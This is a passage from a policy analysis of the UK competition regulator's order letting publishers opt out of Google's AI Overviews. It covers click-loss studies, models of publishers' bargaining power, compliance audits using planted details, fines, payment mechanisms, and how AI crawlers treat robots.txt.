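The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

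On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid links to other websites. People whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61, so the overview reduced clicks by 38 per cent. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. Hiding the overviews did not change how much people searched or how satisfied they were with Google, and hardly anyone noticed they were missing.

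According to PPC Land, a June revision of the study put the loss at 39.8 per cent. It also tested Google's claim that readers who click after seeing an AI Overview are more interested in the page. It found that these readers were no less likely to go straight back to the results and stayed no longer. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a loss of about 40 per cent.

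Agarwal and Sen recruited people through a paid survey site and followed them only in Chrome on desktop computers, so the figure may be different on phones. It is also an average over every kind of website. In the revised version, the loss was clear for searches seeking information but not for those seeking a particular site or something to buy, so newspapers probably stand to lose more than shops.

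An earlier Pew Research Center study found a similar pattern, though with a weaker design. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

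Google shows AI Overviews more often for questions, and people might click on fewer results for those searches anyway. The difference in clicks remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they did not claim that the overviews caused it. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches had taken place, so some users may have seen a different page. They also recorded at most three sources for each overview, so the 1 per cent figure could be too low.

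The loss may grow as Google merges AI Overviews with AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of users to AI Mode for every search, and those who kept using it made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.52 for people using Google as usual. Many in that group dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Five newspapers and one story

The experiment hid the whole AI Overview, which no publisher can do by opting out. Search Engine Land pointed out that an opt-out leaves the overviews in place and changes only which sites can appear in them.

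A small model shows why this matters. Suppose five newspapers have reported the weedkiller ban equally well and share the clicks equally. For 1,000 searches about the ban, Agarwal and Sen's averages give 380 clicks if an AI answer appears and 610 if it doesn't. Assume 40 of the 380 clicks go to links inside the AI answer and 340 to the ordinary links below it. Assume also that Google can write the answer as long as at least one of the five newspapers hasn't opted out, and that the links inside it get 40 clicks in total however few sources it has. The 40 and the equal shares are invented.

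| Who has left | Visits to each newspaper that left | Visits to each newspaper that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 76 |
| One newspaper | 68 | 78 |
| Four newspapers | 68 | 108 |
| All five | 122 | – |

A newspaper that opts out alone loses 8 of its 76 visits, and each of its rivals gains 2. If all five opt out (the bottom row), the AI answer disappears and each newspaper gains 46 visits, or about 60 per cent. All five would like to opt out together, but none has a reason to go first.

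The adviser who described Google's AI deals as a prisoner's dilemma meant that a publisher does better by signing, whatever the others do. In this model, a newspaper does better by staying in only while at least one other stays. The last newspaper gets 108 visits if it stays and 122 if it leaves, so all five could leave and stay out if each trusted the others to do the same.

However, Google could break it cheaply by paying one newspaper slightly more than the value of 14 visits per 1,000 searches. The answer would then stay on the page, and the other four newspapers would each get 68 visits instead of 122. The deals that Google already offers to selected publishers could have this effect even if nobody intended it.

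The model's weakest assumption is that the answer disappears when the newspapers opt out. The council probably announced the ban on its own website, and a broadcaster or local blog may also have covered it. If Google can answer from those sources, each newspaper would still get 68 visits even if all five opted out.

### A story with no substitute

Now suppose that only one newspaper has discovered that the council's contractors kept spraying after the ban. If it stays in the AI answer, it gets all 380 clicks from 1,000 searches about this. If it leaves and Google has no other source, the answer disappears and the newspaper gets 610 clicks, a gain of 230. But if another site has rewritten the story, Google can base an answer on that version. Even if the newspaper keeps all the ordinary clicks, it then gets 340, which is 40 fewer than if it had stayed.

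Most publishers are somewhere between these cases. Let *p* be the share of AI answers citing a publisher that would disappear if it left. The publisher gets 610*p* + 340(1 − *p*) visits if it leaves and 380 if it stays. These are equal when *p* is 40/270, or about 15 per cent, so a publisher should leave if it expects *p* to be higher than that. The threshold is the same for one of the five interchangeable newspapers, but its *p* is close to zero.

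The threshold depends on how many clicks come from links inside AI answers, because a publisher that gets almost none from them risks almost nothing by opting out. If those links bring 10 clicks per 1,000 searches, in line with Pew's 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent.

*p* also varies from story to story, so opting out could cost publishers much less once they can control individual pages, which Google must allow by March 2027. A newspaper could keep its investigation into the contractors out of AI answers but leave in its report of the ban.

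Opting out may also have running costs, such as staff time. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) adds such a cost to a mathematical model of publishers that differ in quality. As AI answers take more from publishers, they first pass through a "dead zone" in which leaving has some advantage but not enough to cover the cost. No publisher leaves until the end of this zone, and then the highest-quality publishers leave first. The zone is wider when the cost is large compared with what a publisher earns through search. If the model is right, a regulator that sees almost no departures cannot tell whether publishers are close to leaving.

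### What one site lost by leaving

*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes excluding the website of Zyppy, a firm that advises on search, from Google's AI features for 28 days in September. Zyppy estimated that the site had been getting 21 per cent of its clicks from these features, where it appeared 500 to 1,000 times a day. Appearances fell to zero within an hour and came back almost as fast when Shepard reversed the setting. That is reassuring for publishers considering a trial, since Google gives no estimate of how long a return takes.

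Google did not yet report clicks from AI features, so Shepard compared the site's total clicks when it was in and out of those features. He estimated that 0.9 per cent of its appearances in AI features led to a click, with a range of 0.7 to 1.1 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent of all its appearances in Google. AI features supplied about a tenth of the site's appearances and, at those rates, a little over a fifth of its clicks.

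At a click rate of 0.9 per cent, 500 to 1,000 appearances a day produce only five to nine clicks, or roughly 125 to 250 over the whole trial. A single popular article could have shifted the total by that much. Zyppy has also worked to get its pages cited in AI answers, so it probably gets more clicks from them than most sites do. Shepard warns readers not to assume that the figures apply to their own sites.

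He also found that ordinary links got about 2 per cent more clicks while the site was in AI answers, perhaps because readers trust a site more if they see it twice. If that is true in general, a publisher that leaves AI answers also loses some ordinary clicks. But it could gain some instead, because readers who no longer find its link in the AI answer may click on the ordinary one. His data come from one small site, so they can't show whether publishers usually lose or gain ordinary clicks.

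Zyppy's figure suggests that a fifth of a newspaper's clicks on pages with AI answers may come through the answers. If so, the threshold in the model would rise from 15 to about 26 per cent of the AI answers that cite the newspaper, and few publishers could expect to remove that many.

### Google's click figures

Since 1 December 2026, Search Console has shown publishers their clicks from Google's AI features, so they no longer have to estimate them. Google said when it announced the figures that these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", and that half of the sites that appear in them daily have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

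That claim is of little use to publishers, because it means the other half do no better in AI features. It also gives equal weight to a hobby site and a national newspaper. A site's overall click rate includes links shown far down the page, where few people click, so a link in an AI answer at the top should often have a higher rate.

Wilson-Beales examined the new figures for a number of websites, mostly publishers', and warned that the sites were not a fair sample. The typical site got a noticeable minority of its search clicks from AI features, usually at a lower click-through rate than its overall rate. Every site appeared in AI features more often in the second of the two periods he compared, but the click-through rate fell for most. In Discover, AI features accounted for a large part of most publishers' appearances but a much smaller part of their clicks. He gave no figures for individual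 sites, so readers cannot check how large the differences were.

He advised publishers to add up their clicks from AI features and treat the total as the traffic they would risk by opting out. The actual loss could be smaller, because some of those readers may arrive through ordinary links instead. The total also leaves out readers a publisher might win back.

The new figures show a publisher roughly what it would lose by opting out, but not how many readers AI answers have kept away, or how often an answer would disappear without its pages. An editor who knows only the likely loss will tend to stay in. The figures should still help publishers choose where to experiment. For example, a newspaper that gets 2 per cent of its recipe clicks from AI features can exclude its recipes for a month at little risk.

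Publishers would learn more from pooled results, but Google does not yet supply the AI figures through the Search Console API, so a trade body would have to ask its members to export them by hand.

### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

Publishers have more experience of refusing other AI companies than of refusing Google. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 newspaper sites, most of which blocked AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. Within six weeks of blocking, a site's weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent relative to sites that had not yet blocked or never did.

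Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was clearly different from zero. The source that tracked activity in people's browsers, and so excluded automated visits, gave a range from a 15 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Among the 500 largest news sites, it was clear only for the top 50.

Zhao and Berman think readership most likely fell because chatbots mentioned the newspapers less, so fewer readers thought of visiting them directly. That effect would be surprisingly quick, because a model that had trained on a newspaper before the block would go on mentioning it. Their estimates of blocking's effect also cover only the period before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. The study is better evidence that blocking did not increase large newspapers' readership than that it reduced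 it by 7 per cent.

The effect of blocking on publishers' traffic may depend mainly on which type of crawler they block. Liu cites a 2026 study by Lin in which news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking its training crawler. If that also holds for Google, publishers can probably refuse training through Google-Extended without losing much traffic. Opting out of AI answers is riskier because those answers send some readers to publishers' sites.

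### Withdrawals before AI answers

German publishers faced a similar choice in 2014. A 2013 law had given them a right over how search engines used their articles, and Google responded by removing snippets and pictures for publishers that would not let it use them for free. Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild* and *Die Welt*, accepted the removal for four of its sites. After about two weeks, it reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40 per cent and visits from Google News by almost 80 per cent. It then gave Google a free licence.

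Those were Axel Springer's own figures, and it had a reason to show how powerful Google was. But Google's 2019 research found a 45 per cent loss from a similar display. Axel Springer's rivals had kept their snippets, so readers could go to them instead, as they can when one of the five newspapers in the model leaves. Axel Springer's loss was much larger than the loss in the model because it gave up the text beneath its ordinary links, which the UK order is meant to protect.

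Every publisher in Spain left Google News at once in December 2014, when Google closed the service there rather than pay under a new law. Liu cites studies that found news sites lost visits in both countries. Those losses are a reason for caution about the bottom row of the model, because publishers gain from leaving together only if the service keeps more readers away from their sites than it sends to them. Google News mostly displayed headlines and links, whereas AI Overviews answer the reader's question. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews kept more readers away from sites than they sent.

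Google has also tested what it would lose without news publishers. From November 2024, it removed results from European news publishers for 1 per cent of its users in eight EU countries. In March 2025 it reported that people had used Google 0.8 per cent less and that its advertising revenue had not measurably changed.

If the result is right, Google would lose little money even if every newspaper left together. But the test has weaknesses. Google designed it and published the results while in dispute with publishers over payment. Searches about the news attract few advertisements, so revenue is a poor measure of how much users value news, and people who stop trusting a search engine may take more than a few months to leave it. Google removed ordinary links as well as text, and did not test how good its AI answers are without news sites, which would matter more to negotiations over AI.

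### Whether the threat to leave is worth anything

The CMA told Digiday that its order strengthens publishers' bargaining power with Google. The argument is sound but incomplete. Before the opt-out, a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by damaging its place in search, so Google could ignore any threat to leave. Publishers can now leave with much less damage.

However, a publisher's threat to leave is effective only if leaving would also hurt Google. When one of the five newspapers leaves, it loses 8 visits and Google's answer stays much the same. The CMA expected AI answers to keep working after opt-outs, because Google's index usually contains a substitute. That expectation helped to show that the order would not burden Google too much, but wherever it is correct, threatening to leave gives a publisher no bargaining power.

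The CMA could still be right about publishers that Google can't easily replace, but those publishers have bargaining power only if many people also search for their material. A local newspaper is often the only source for what its council does, yet so few people search for that news that losing the newspaper would hardly affect Google. The publishers that meet both conditions are mostly large newsrooms with exclusive reporting and specialist sites with data or reviews that nobody else has.

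Publishers' behaviour is consistent with this, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders cannot see the Search Console setting, but they can see whether AI Overviews still cite a site that keeps its ranking. Liu checked archived American results for about 129,000 search terms, focusing on some 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so had the most obvious reason to opt out. Liu found no sign that more of them had dropped out by mid-November.

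Of the 423 large AI-blocking sites that Liu tracked individually, only Reuters disappeared from AI Overviews. They cited it on half of the pages where it ranked in September and on none of 108 such pages in November, though its ordinary listings kept their snippets. Reuters has not said whether it opted out, but in June one of its managers told Digiday that the company would probably test the control. If this is a test, it may understate what a hard-to-replace publisher could achieve by opting out, because Google can still use the copies of Reuters stories on news sites that buy them.

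Liu concludes that damage to search rankings was not the reason most of these sites had stayed in AI answers. That seems right for the first eleven weeks, although the study could miss short trials and sites that excluded only a directory, and it ended before Google released its click figures. Liu also accepts that a right to leave can help publishers who never use it, since Google may pay them more to stay. The number of opt-outs therefore can't show whether the CMA's claim is true. The evidence would be in the prices Google pays, though Google agreed some of its AI deals before the control existed.

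Some publishers think the opt-out is unusable, and Digiday reported that Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, expects Google to present low take-up as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. The article also suggested that publishers with many subscribers might experiment with opting out. Some large publishers have modelled leaving Google altogether. People Inc., a large American magazine group, lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, and smaller companies could not absorb a loss on that scale.

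Bargaining together would help publishers that Google can replace individually. In the model, five newspapers acting together can remove the AI answer, though none can do so alone. But an agreement between competitors to withhold content can break competition law, so they would need an exemption or clear guidance from the CMA. The group would also need enough members that Google could not keep providing AI answers by paying one newspaper outside it.

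Neither publishers nor the CMA knows how much worse AI answers would be if particular publishers left. Google could measure this without anyone opting out, by regenerating its answers to a sample of past searches without the pages of one publisher or a group and counting how many disappear or become less accurate. The CMA could ask for the results by type of publisher. A publisher whose absence made no difference would learn that it should stay in or join a group, while one whose absence made many answers worse would know what to ask for in its next negotiation with Google.

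## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

In May 2011 the browser choice screen that Microsoft had promised the European Commission stopped appearing on some Windows computers because of a fault that came with Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7. In December 2011 Microsoft wrongly told the Commission in a compliance report that the screen was reaching every computer it should. The fault went unaddressed for 14 months, until July 2012, when the Commission passed on complaints that some users had never seen the screen. Microsoft blamed a technical error and had a fix ready within days.

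The Commission found that 15 million users had missed the screen. In March 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, said he had trusted the company's reports, and Microsoft may well have believed them too. Anyone who set up a new Windows 7 computer in Europe could have seen the fault, but nobody was assigned to check. Mozilla later said that Firefox downloads linked to the screen had fallen by 63 per cent. At the time, that fall alone did not show a breach, because downloads, like a publisher's traffic, can fall for many reasons.

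The 2002 decree that settled the US government's case against Microsoft set up a technical committee of three software experts to monitor the company's compliance. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and had to give it offices at the company, access to source code and the chance to question staff.

Much of the committee's work concerned the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with Microsoft's servers. The decree required Microsoft to license these protocols to rivals, with documentation good enough to build compatible products. The committee's engineers tried to write software from the documentation and found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft agreed to extend this part of the decree beyond its planned end in 2007. It expired in May 2011.

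Engineers who routinely tested new versions of Windows would probably have noticed that the browser screen was missing. But inside access did not make Microsoft fix problems quickly, since the documentation took years. The committee could advise the government, but the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court.

### What Google has to report

The CMA has chosen an approach closer to the European one, in which the company reports on itself, but it asks for more detail than the Commission seems to have received from Microsoft. The CMA expected Google to submit a written plan within a month of the order, covering Google's internal policies, the technical means of monitoring and enforcing them, and who would oversee the work.

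Google also has to appoint a Nominated Officer, who monitors compliance and submits the reports. In each report, the officer declares that they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that it is complete and accurate. Microsoft's 2011 report could have met that standard if its signatory had asked the engineers and received an honest but mistaken answer.

Google's first two reports are due in January and July 2027, and later ones annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Besides figures on take-up, the CMA wants each report to include:

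- the steps Google has taken to make sure each control works, for example adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make it fail
- the methods and results of any internal or external audits

- complaints from outsiders about compliance, and what Google did about them.

The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary of its compliance reports or a version without confidential material. The weak point in the reporting rules is that they mention adversarial testing only as an example. Google could describe its engineering reviews instead and never try to extract a withheld page from its own AI answers. The CMA could amend the rules to make such tests compulsory and set a minimum number.

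The CMA also has to judge whether the order is helping publishers, because it could fail to do so even if Google complies fully. To assess usage, it will look at which kinds of publishers adopt the controls and what stops the others. To assess outcomes, it will consider publishers' impressions, clicks and referrals, their deals with Google, and perhaps the number of links in AI answers and whether readers trust them.

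It has not said what figures would count as success. If publishers' clicks from Google fell by 10 per cent in a year, publishers would blame AI answers and Google might blame a fall in interest in news. Both could be partly right. A benchmark would stop each side from choosing its own measure afterwards, though it would not show what caused the fall.

According to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, the regulator intended to wait 12 months after imposing the order before deciding on further action. That period ends on 3 June 2027, when the main duties will have applied for six months and page-level control for three. Google's first report on the controls in regular use is due a month later, so the CMA will have to collect its own evidence in the spring or postpone the decision.

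### The audit that the CMA dropped

Cloudflare, DMG Media, the Financial Times and several trade bodies had supported the independent initial audit in the CMA's January draft. They argued that a baseline audit would give publishers confidence, and that independent scrutiny should then continue alongside Google's own reports. The News Media Association, a UK trade body, suggested focusing on the areas of highest risk. Guardian Media Group, in its *GMG response*, proposed audit measures for all the draft search requirements, not just this one.

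Google said that the proposed compliance rules were burdensome and could divert resources from innovation and investment in the UK. It argued that internal processes and governance should be enough to show that it was complying. The CMA replied that a designated firm is responsible for demonstrating its compliance, that the regulator should weight its checks by risk, and that the plan and reports made an initial audit unnecessary. If concerns arise, the CMA can demand information, commission a report from an independent expert or open an investigation.

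The CMA thought compliance costs were likely to be small relative to the benefits, so cost is a poor reason for dropping the audit. Timing would have been a better one, because an auditor who arrived on 3 December 2026, when most of the duties took effect, would have found no page-level control and only one day of compliance to examine. That is a reason to hold the audit in the summer of 2027, when the system should be complete, rather than wait until somebody complains.

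Waiting for complaints works only if outsiders can see the problem. Microsoft's missing screen was visible and still lasted 14 months. Some of what Google must do is visible in the same way, but much of it is not:

| Possible breach | What an outsider can see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No control for single pages after 3 March 2027 | Any site owner can check | Nothing more |
| Links to an excluded site in AI answers | The links, and any impressions in Search Console | Google's record of when the exclusion took effect |
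| Withheld text used in an AI answer without a link | Sometimes, with a planted detail | Logs of the pages passed to the model |
| Wrong click figures | Large errors, by comparison with the site's own records | Google's raw click data |
| A penalty in ranking | A large drop, by comparing directories | Google's ranking signals and experiments |
| Training on withheld text | Very little | Records of training data and their sources |
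| Paying somebody to crawl a withheld site | Very little | Contracts and payments |

Outsiders can check most of what Google displays but little of what it does with text beforehand. They can partly check its click figures. A newspaper can count the visits that Google labels as coming from AI features and compare the total with the one in Search Console. Small differences are expected, because some readers close the page before the newspaper's software counts them. The newspaper can't check Google's impression figures this way, because only Google knows how often it showed a link.

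The third row matters most to a publisher that has opted out. The publisher will probably find out if an AI answer uses its withheld text and links to it. Without a link, the publisher gets no credit and has no obvious sign that its text was used despite the opt-out.

### Testing for leaks with planted details

Publishers can look for such leaks by planting details on their own pages. The newspaper with the weedkiller story has excluded its recipes from AI answers, but not its news. It publishes a recipe for market buns that calls for exactly 13 caraway seeds, a detail found nowhere else. The detail does readers no harm, since the buns do contain 13 seeds. The newspaper waits for Google to index the page, allows several more days for the exclusion to take effect, and checks that the recipe appears in ordinary results. Then it asks Google how many caraway seeds go into the buns.

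If the AI answer gives the number 13, the opt-out control has probably failed. Before concluding that, the newspaper has to search for copies of the recipe, because another site may have republished it without opting out of AI answers. The newspaper should also repeat the question and save dated images of the results page. If Google shows no AI answer, or one that doesn't give the number, the control has passed that test.

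The newspaper also needs comparison pages in a directory that it has not excluded. These show how often Google's AI repeats a planted detail from a page it is allowed to use. If it never does, the absence of planted details from the excluded recipes is not evidence that Google respected the exclusion.

One question is weak evidence, so the newspaper plants details on many pages and asks 300 questions, none of which produces a leak. If the true leak rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The newspaper can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. The rule of three gives the same limit more quickly, by dividing 3 by the number of leak-free tests.

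That limit assumes that the test catches every leak. If Google's AI repeated the planted detail for only 60 per cent of the comparison pages, the 300 questions count as about 180, and the limit rises to 3 divided by 180, or 1.7 per cent.

Even 1 per cent is a lot for a search engine of Google's size. For illustration, assume that 40 million people in the UK each see ten AI answers a month, and that one answer in 100 would have used a withheld page if the publisher had not opted out. That makes 4 million answers a month in which the control has to work:

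| Questions with no leak | Leak rate probably below | Leaks a month that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 400 |

Real faults also tend to cluster. Microsoft's fault affected only computers with one version of Windows. A fault in Google's control might affect every site with a particular kind of address, or only answers on phones. A test using 300 questions about one newspaper's recipes could easily miss it. A trade body would learn more by testing 300 sites once each, across different devices and AI features. It would have to do this by hand or with Google's permission, because Google's terms forbid automated searches of this kind.

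The 2024 Act that created the UK regime lets the CMA require a designated firm to generate information or carry out a specified test, so the CMA does not have to rely on running searches itself. It could take a random sample of a million AI answers shown in the UK, have Google list the pages its systems passed to the model for each, and compare them with the pages that publishers had excluded at the time. Without the control, on the assumption above, about 10,000 of those answers would have used an excluded page. Finding no match would put the leak rate below about 0.03 per cent. This method would also catch pages that influenced an answer without supplying any recognisable detail.

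However, a log can be incomplete if part of the system fetches text without recording it. Planted pages are a good way to find such gaps. If an answer contains the 13 caraway seeds but the log shows no visit to the recipe, the log is incomplete. The two tests work better together than alone, and the CMA could ask publishers to supply planted pages without telling Google which they are.

Publishers can already send the CMA comments on their experience with Google's changes. They should send evidence of a leak to Google as well, because Google has to summarise the complaints it receives and the CMA can compare that summary with what publishers have told it directly.

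### Fines and orders

One leak would not necessarily be a breach. The order requires "effective controls", and the CMA has not said what error rate that allows. It could reasonably tolerate rare leaks that Google repairs quickly, and treat a fault that Google knew about and did not fix as a breach. Publishers and Google would both benefit from knowing in advance what counts as a breach.

If the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a conduct investigation, which it normally has to finish within six months. In urgent cases it can impose an interim order before reaching a conclusion. If it finds a breach, it can order Google to stop and to repair the damage. It can also fine Google up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, as the law firm Muckle LLP notes, and impose daily penalties if Google disobeys an order.

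The CMA cannot fine Google if Google had a reasonable excuse for the breach. It must also close an investigation if Google proves that its conduct benefits users more than it harms competition and that it meets some further conditions. If Google appeals against a fine, the Competition Appeal Tribunal can reconsider the merits. Google's other appeals must rest on narrower legal grounds.

A publisher can also sue Google for harm caused by a breach, without waiting for the CMA. Few are likely to sue alone, since Google holds the evidence and a newspaper's loss from a few leaks would be small.

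Six months would be quick by European standards. The Commission opened its Digital Markets Act investigation into Google's treatment of its own services in search in March 2024 and reached a decision on 23 July 2026. It fined Google €460 million in that case and €430 million for restricting app developers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

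According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, the Commission dated the breach from March 2024, so it had lasted 28 months. The decision covers Google's shopping, flight and hotel units and its solitaire game, but not AI Overviews. The search fine was 0.13 per cent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or about 11 hours of turnover. Microsoft's fine in 2013 equalled between three and four days of its turnover.

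The Commission also gave Google 60 days to change its conduct. If Google does not, the Commission may charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). On Rijo's figures the maximum is nearly €50 million a day, so ten days of delay could cost more than the fine for the previous 28 months. The Dutch penalties on Apple were far too small to have that effect.

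Appeals add years to a case, but they need not delay compliance. The EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal against its 2018 Android fine only on 2 July 2026, after a lower court had reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google's contracts with phone makers had changed long before then. In France, by contrast, the competition authority fined Google twice over its dealings with press publishers, the second time for breaking promises Google had made after the first fine.

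A smaller fine can deter a company that is likely to be caught. Suppose a loophole is worth £50 million a year to Google and lasts for two years. If Google expected a one in five chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed £500 million to make the loophole unprofitable on average. At a four in five chance, a fine above £125 million would be enough. These figures are invented, and Google's staff may also care about the law and the company's reputation. But the example shows why regular testing could deter breaches without relying on a very large maximum fine that the CMA may never impose.

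The UK's six-month period also starts only when the CMA opens a formal investigation. The CMA could spend several months gathering evidence first, and probably would if it needed Google's logs to prove the fault. If a publisher reported a leak in February 2027, the CMA might issue an order by the end of that year, provided nobody asked for more time.

### Payment terms set by the regulator

Google could comply fully and publishers might still earn nothing from AI answers. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA has told a parliamentary committee that it is ready to work on payment for content if the order does not secure a fair exchange of value. It could also use an independent audit, tighten the notes or change the order, for example to require separate crawlers. Work on payment is the strongest of these steps,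 because the 2024 Act ultimately lets the CMA set a price.

The Act calls this the final offer mechanism. Google and a publisher would each submit one proposal for payment, and the CMA would have to choose one of them rather than a figure in between. This gives each side a reason to make a moderate offer. If the CMA thinks a newspaper's content is worth £1.5 million a year, and Google offers £500,000 while the newspaper asks for £3 million, Google's offer is closer and would probably win. If the newspaper had asked for £2 million, its offer would have been closer.

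The CMA cannot use the mechanism under the current order, because it made that order under powers concerning bundling, information and the presentation of choices, and the mechanism needs a requirement about fair payment terms. The CMA would have to impose such a requirement, find that Google had broken it, order Google to comply, and then find that Google had not complied. It would also have to conclude that its other powers could not solve the problem in a reasonable time.

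Even if everything went smoothly, this would take most of the time left before Google's designation expires on 10 October 2030. If the CMA decided in June 2027 to act, it might consult that autumn and impose a payment requirement in early 2028. Google would have six months to prepare, so the rule would apply from that summer. An investigation that began in the autumn could produce an order in spring 2029. If Google disobeyed, the CMA might start the final offer process late that year and would then have up to six months to choose an offer. It would therefore set the first price in the spring or summer of 2030.

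The CMA might renew the designation, and Google might settle long before the last step. Australia's experience suggests that most of the effect comes from the threat of enforcement. In February 2021 its parliament passed a bargaining code that let the government designate a platform. A designated platform would have to negotiate with news businesses and accept final-offer arbitration if talks failed. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook removed news there for about a week, until the government agreed to amendments.

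Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers to avoid being designated, and the government never designated either company. A government review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements. The former head of the competition authority estimated their value at over A$200 million a year, though the terms were confidential. But companies don't have to renew voluntary deals, and in March 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would not renew its agreements. That December the government proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

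Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, with arbitration as the last resort. Meta refused to take part and blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from that August. Google negotiated an exemption, agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a body that shares the money among publishers. The government's earlier draft rules implied a payment of about C$172 million a year. The arrangement still has an advantage over Australia's, because small publishers receive a share without striking their own deals.

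Neither country's arbitrators ever set a price for Google, so there is no evidence on how well regulators would set one. The payments followed political pressure. Their size depended on how much each company wanted to keep news on its service, and Meta decided it could do without news.

Google's position in the UK differs from Meta's in Canada because Google would be paying to use publishers' text in AI answers, not for links. A platform that refuses to pay for links has to remove them, which also hurts publishers. Google could refuse to pay for AI use and stop using British publishers' text in its answers while still listing their pages. The CMA would have to write the payment requirement so that Google could not remove those links. Publishers would then be in roughly the same position as if they had all opted out together, and better off only if Google had no other sources for its answers.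 A payment rule would therefore give most to the publishers that the opt-out helps, those whose work Google cannot easily replace. For the others, the CMA would have to decide whether a fair price should reflect more than what Google would lose without them.

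## Opt-outs addressed to AI companies outside the order

The CMA's powers under its order, from demanding logs to changing the rules, apply only to Google. If the local newspaper's excluded recipes turn up in ChatGPT or Perplexity, the CMA cannot make OpenAI or Perplexity remove them. The CMA explains in its final decision that it can impose conduct requirements only on a firm with strategic market status, and only for the activity in which the firm has that status.

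To designate an AI company, the CMA would have to carry out an investigation lasting up to nine months. The company would need a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, and the CMA would have to find that it had substantial and entrenched market power. A company whose chatbot had tens of millions of British users could still fail the market-power test if those users could easily switch to another chatbot.

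The order is limited to Google because it responded to Google's power in search. A newspaper can refuse OpenAI without losing its place in Google's search results, but it depends on requests, contracts, technical blocks and copyright to make that refusal effective.

### Requests, contracts and blocks

Most sites make the request in robots.txt. Crawler operators informally agreed on the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a formal specification in 2022, which includes a warning that the rules are no substitute for real access controls. Operators have no general duty to read the file. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass when he dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt.

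Rules usually address crawlers by name, so a site owner has to know the names. The newspaper can block OpenAI's GPTBot but miss a start-up's crawler that appeared last week. A rule for all crawlers would cover the new one, but also any search engine the newspaper forgot to exempt.

Contracts give publishers firmer protection than opt-outs. The Guardian and the Financial Times both have agreements with OpenAI, and either could sue if OpenAI broke the terms. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and few AI companies will negotiate with a local newspaper.

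A site can also refuse to serve a crawler. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, so the block also covers sites whose owners would never edit a robots.txt file. Blocking works only if the server recognises the crawler, so it stops companies that identify their crawlers honestly but often misses those that don't.

### Which visitors obey robots.txt

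AI companies send three kinds of visitor, and their stated policies differ:

| Visitor | Examples | What the copy is for | Operator's stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot | Training future models | Obeys |
| Search crawler | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | An index that supports chatbot answers | Obeys |
| Fetch triggered by a user | ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User, Claude-User | Answering one person's question | Anthropic obeys; OpenAI says the rules may not apply; Perplexity generally ignores them |

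Researchers can easily count sites' requests to crawlers because the files containing them are public. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) does this for start-ups' websites. Checking whether crawlers obey the requests requires a site's server records.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a controlled test using 40 days of web logs from the researchers' own institution, covering 130 bots that identified themselves. The researchers changed the robots.txt rules in stages, from asking bots to slow down to telling them to stay out altogether.

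For the strictest rule, they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt. A compliant bot requests only that file and scores 1, but a bot that requests it nine times and then takes one page still scores 0.9. The measure therefore overstates the compliance of a disobedient bot that checks the file often.

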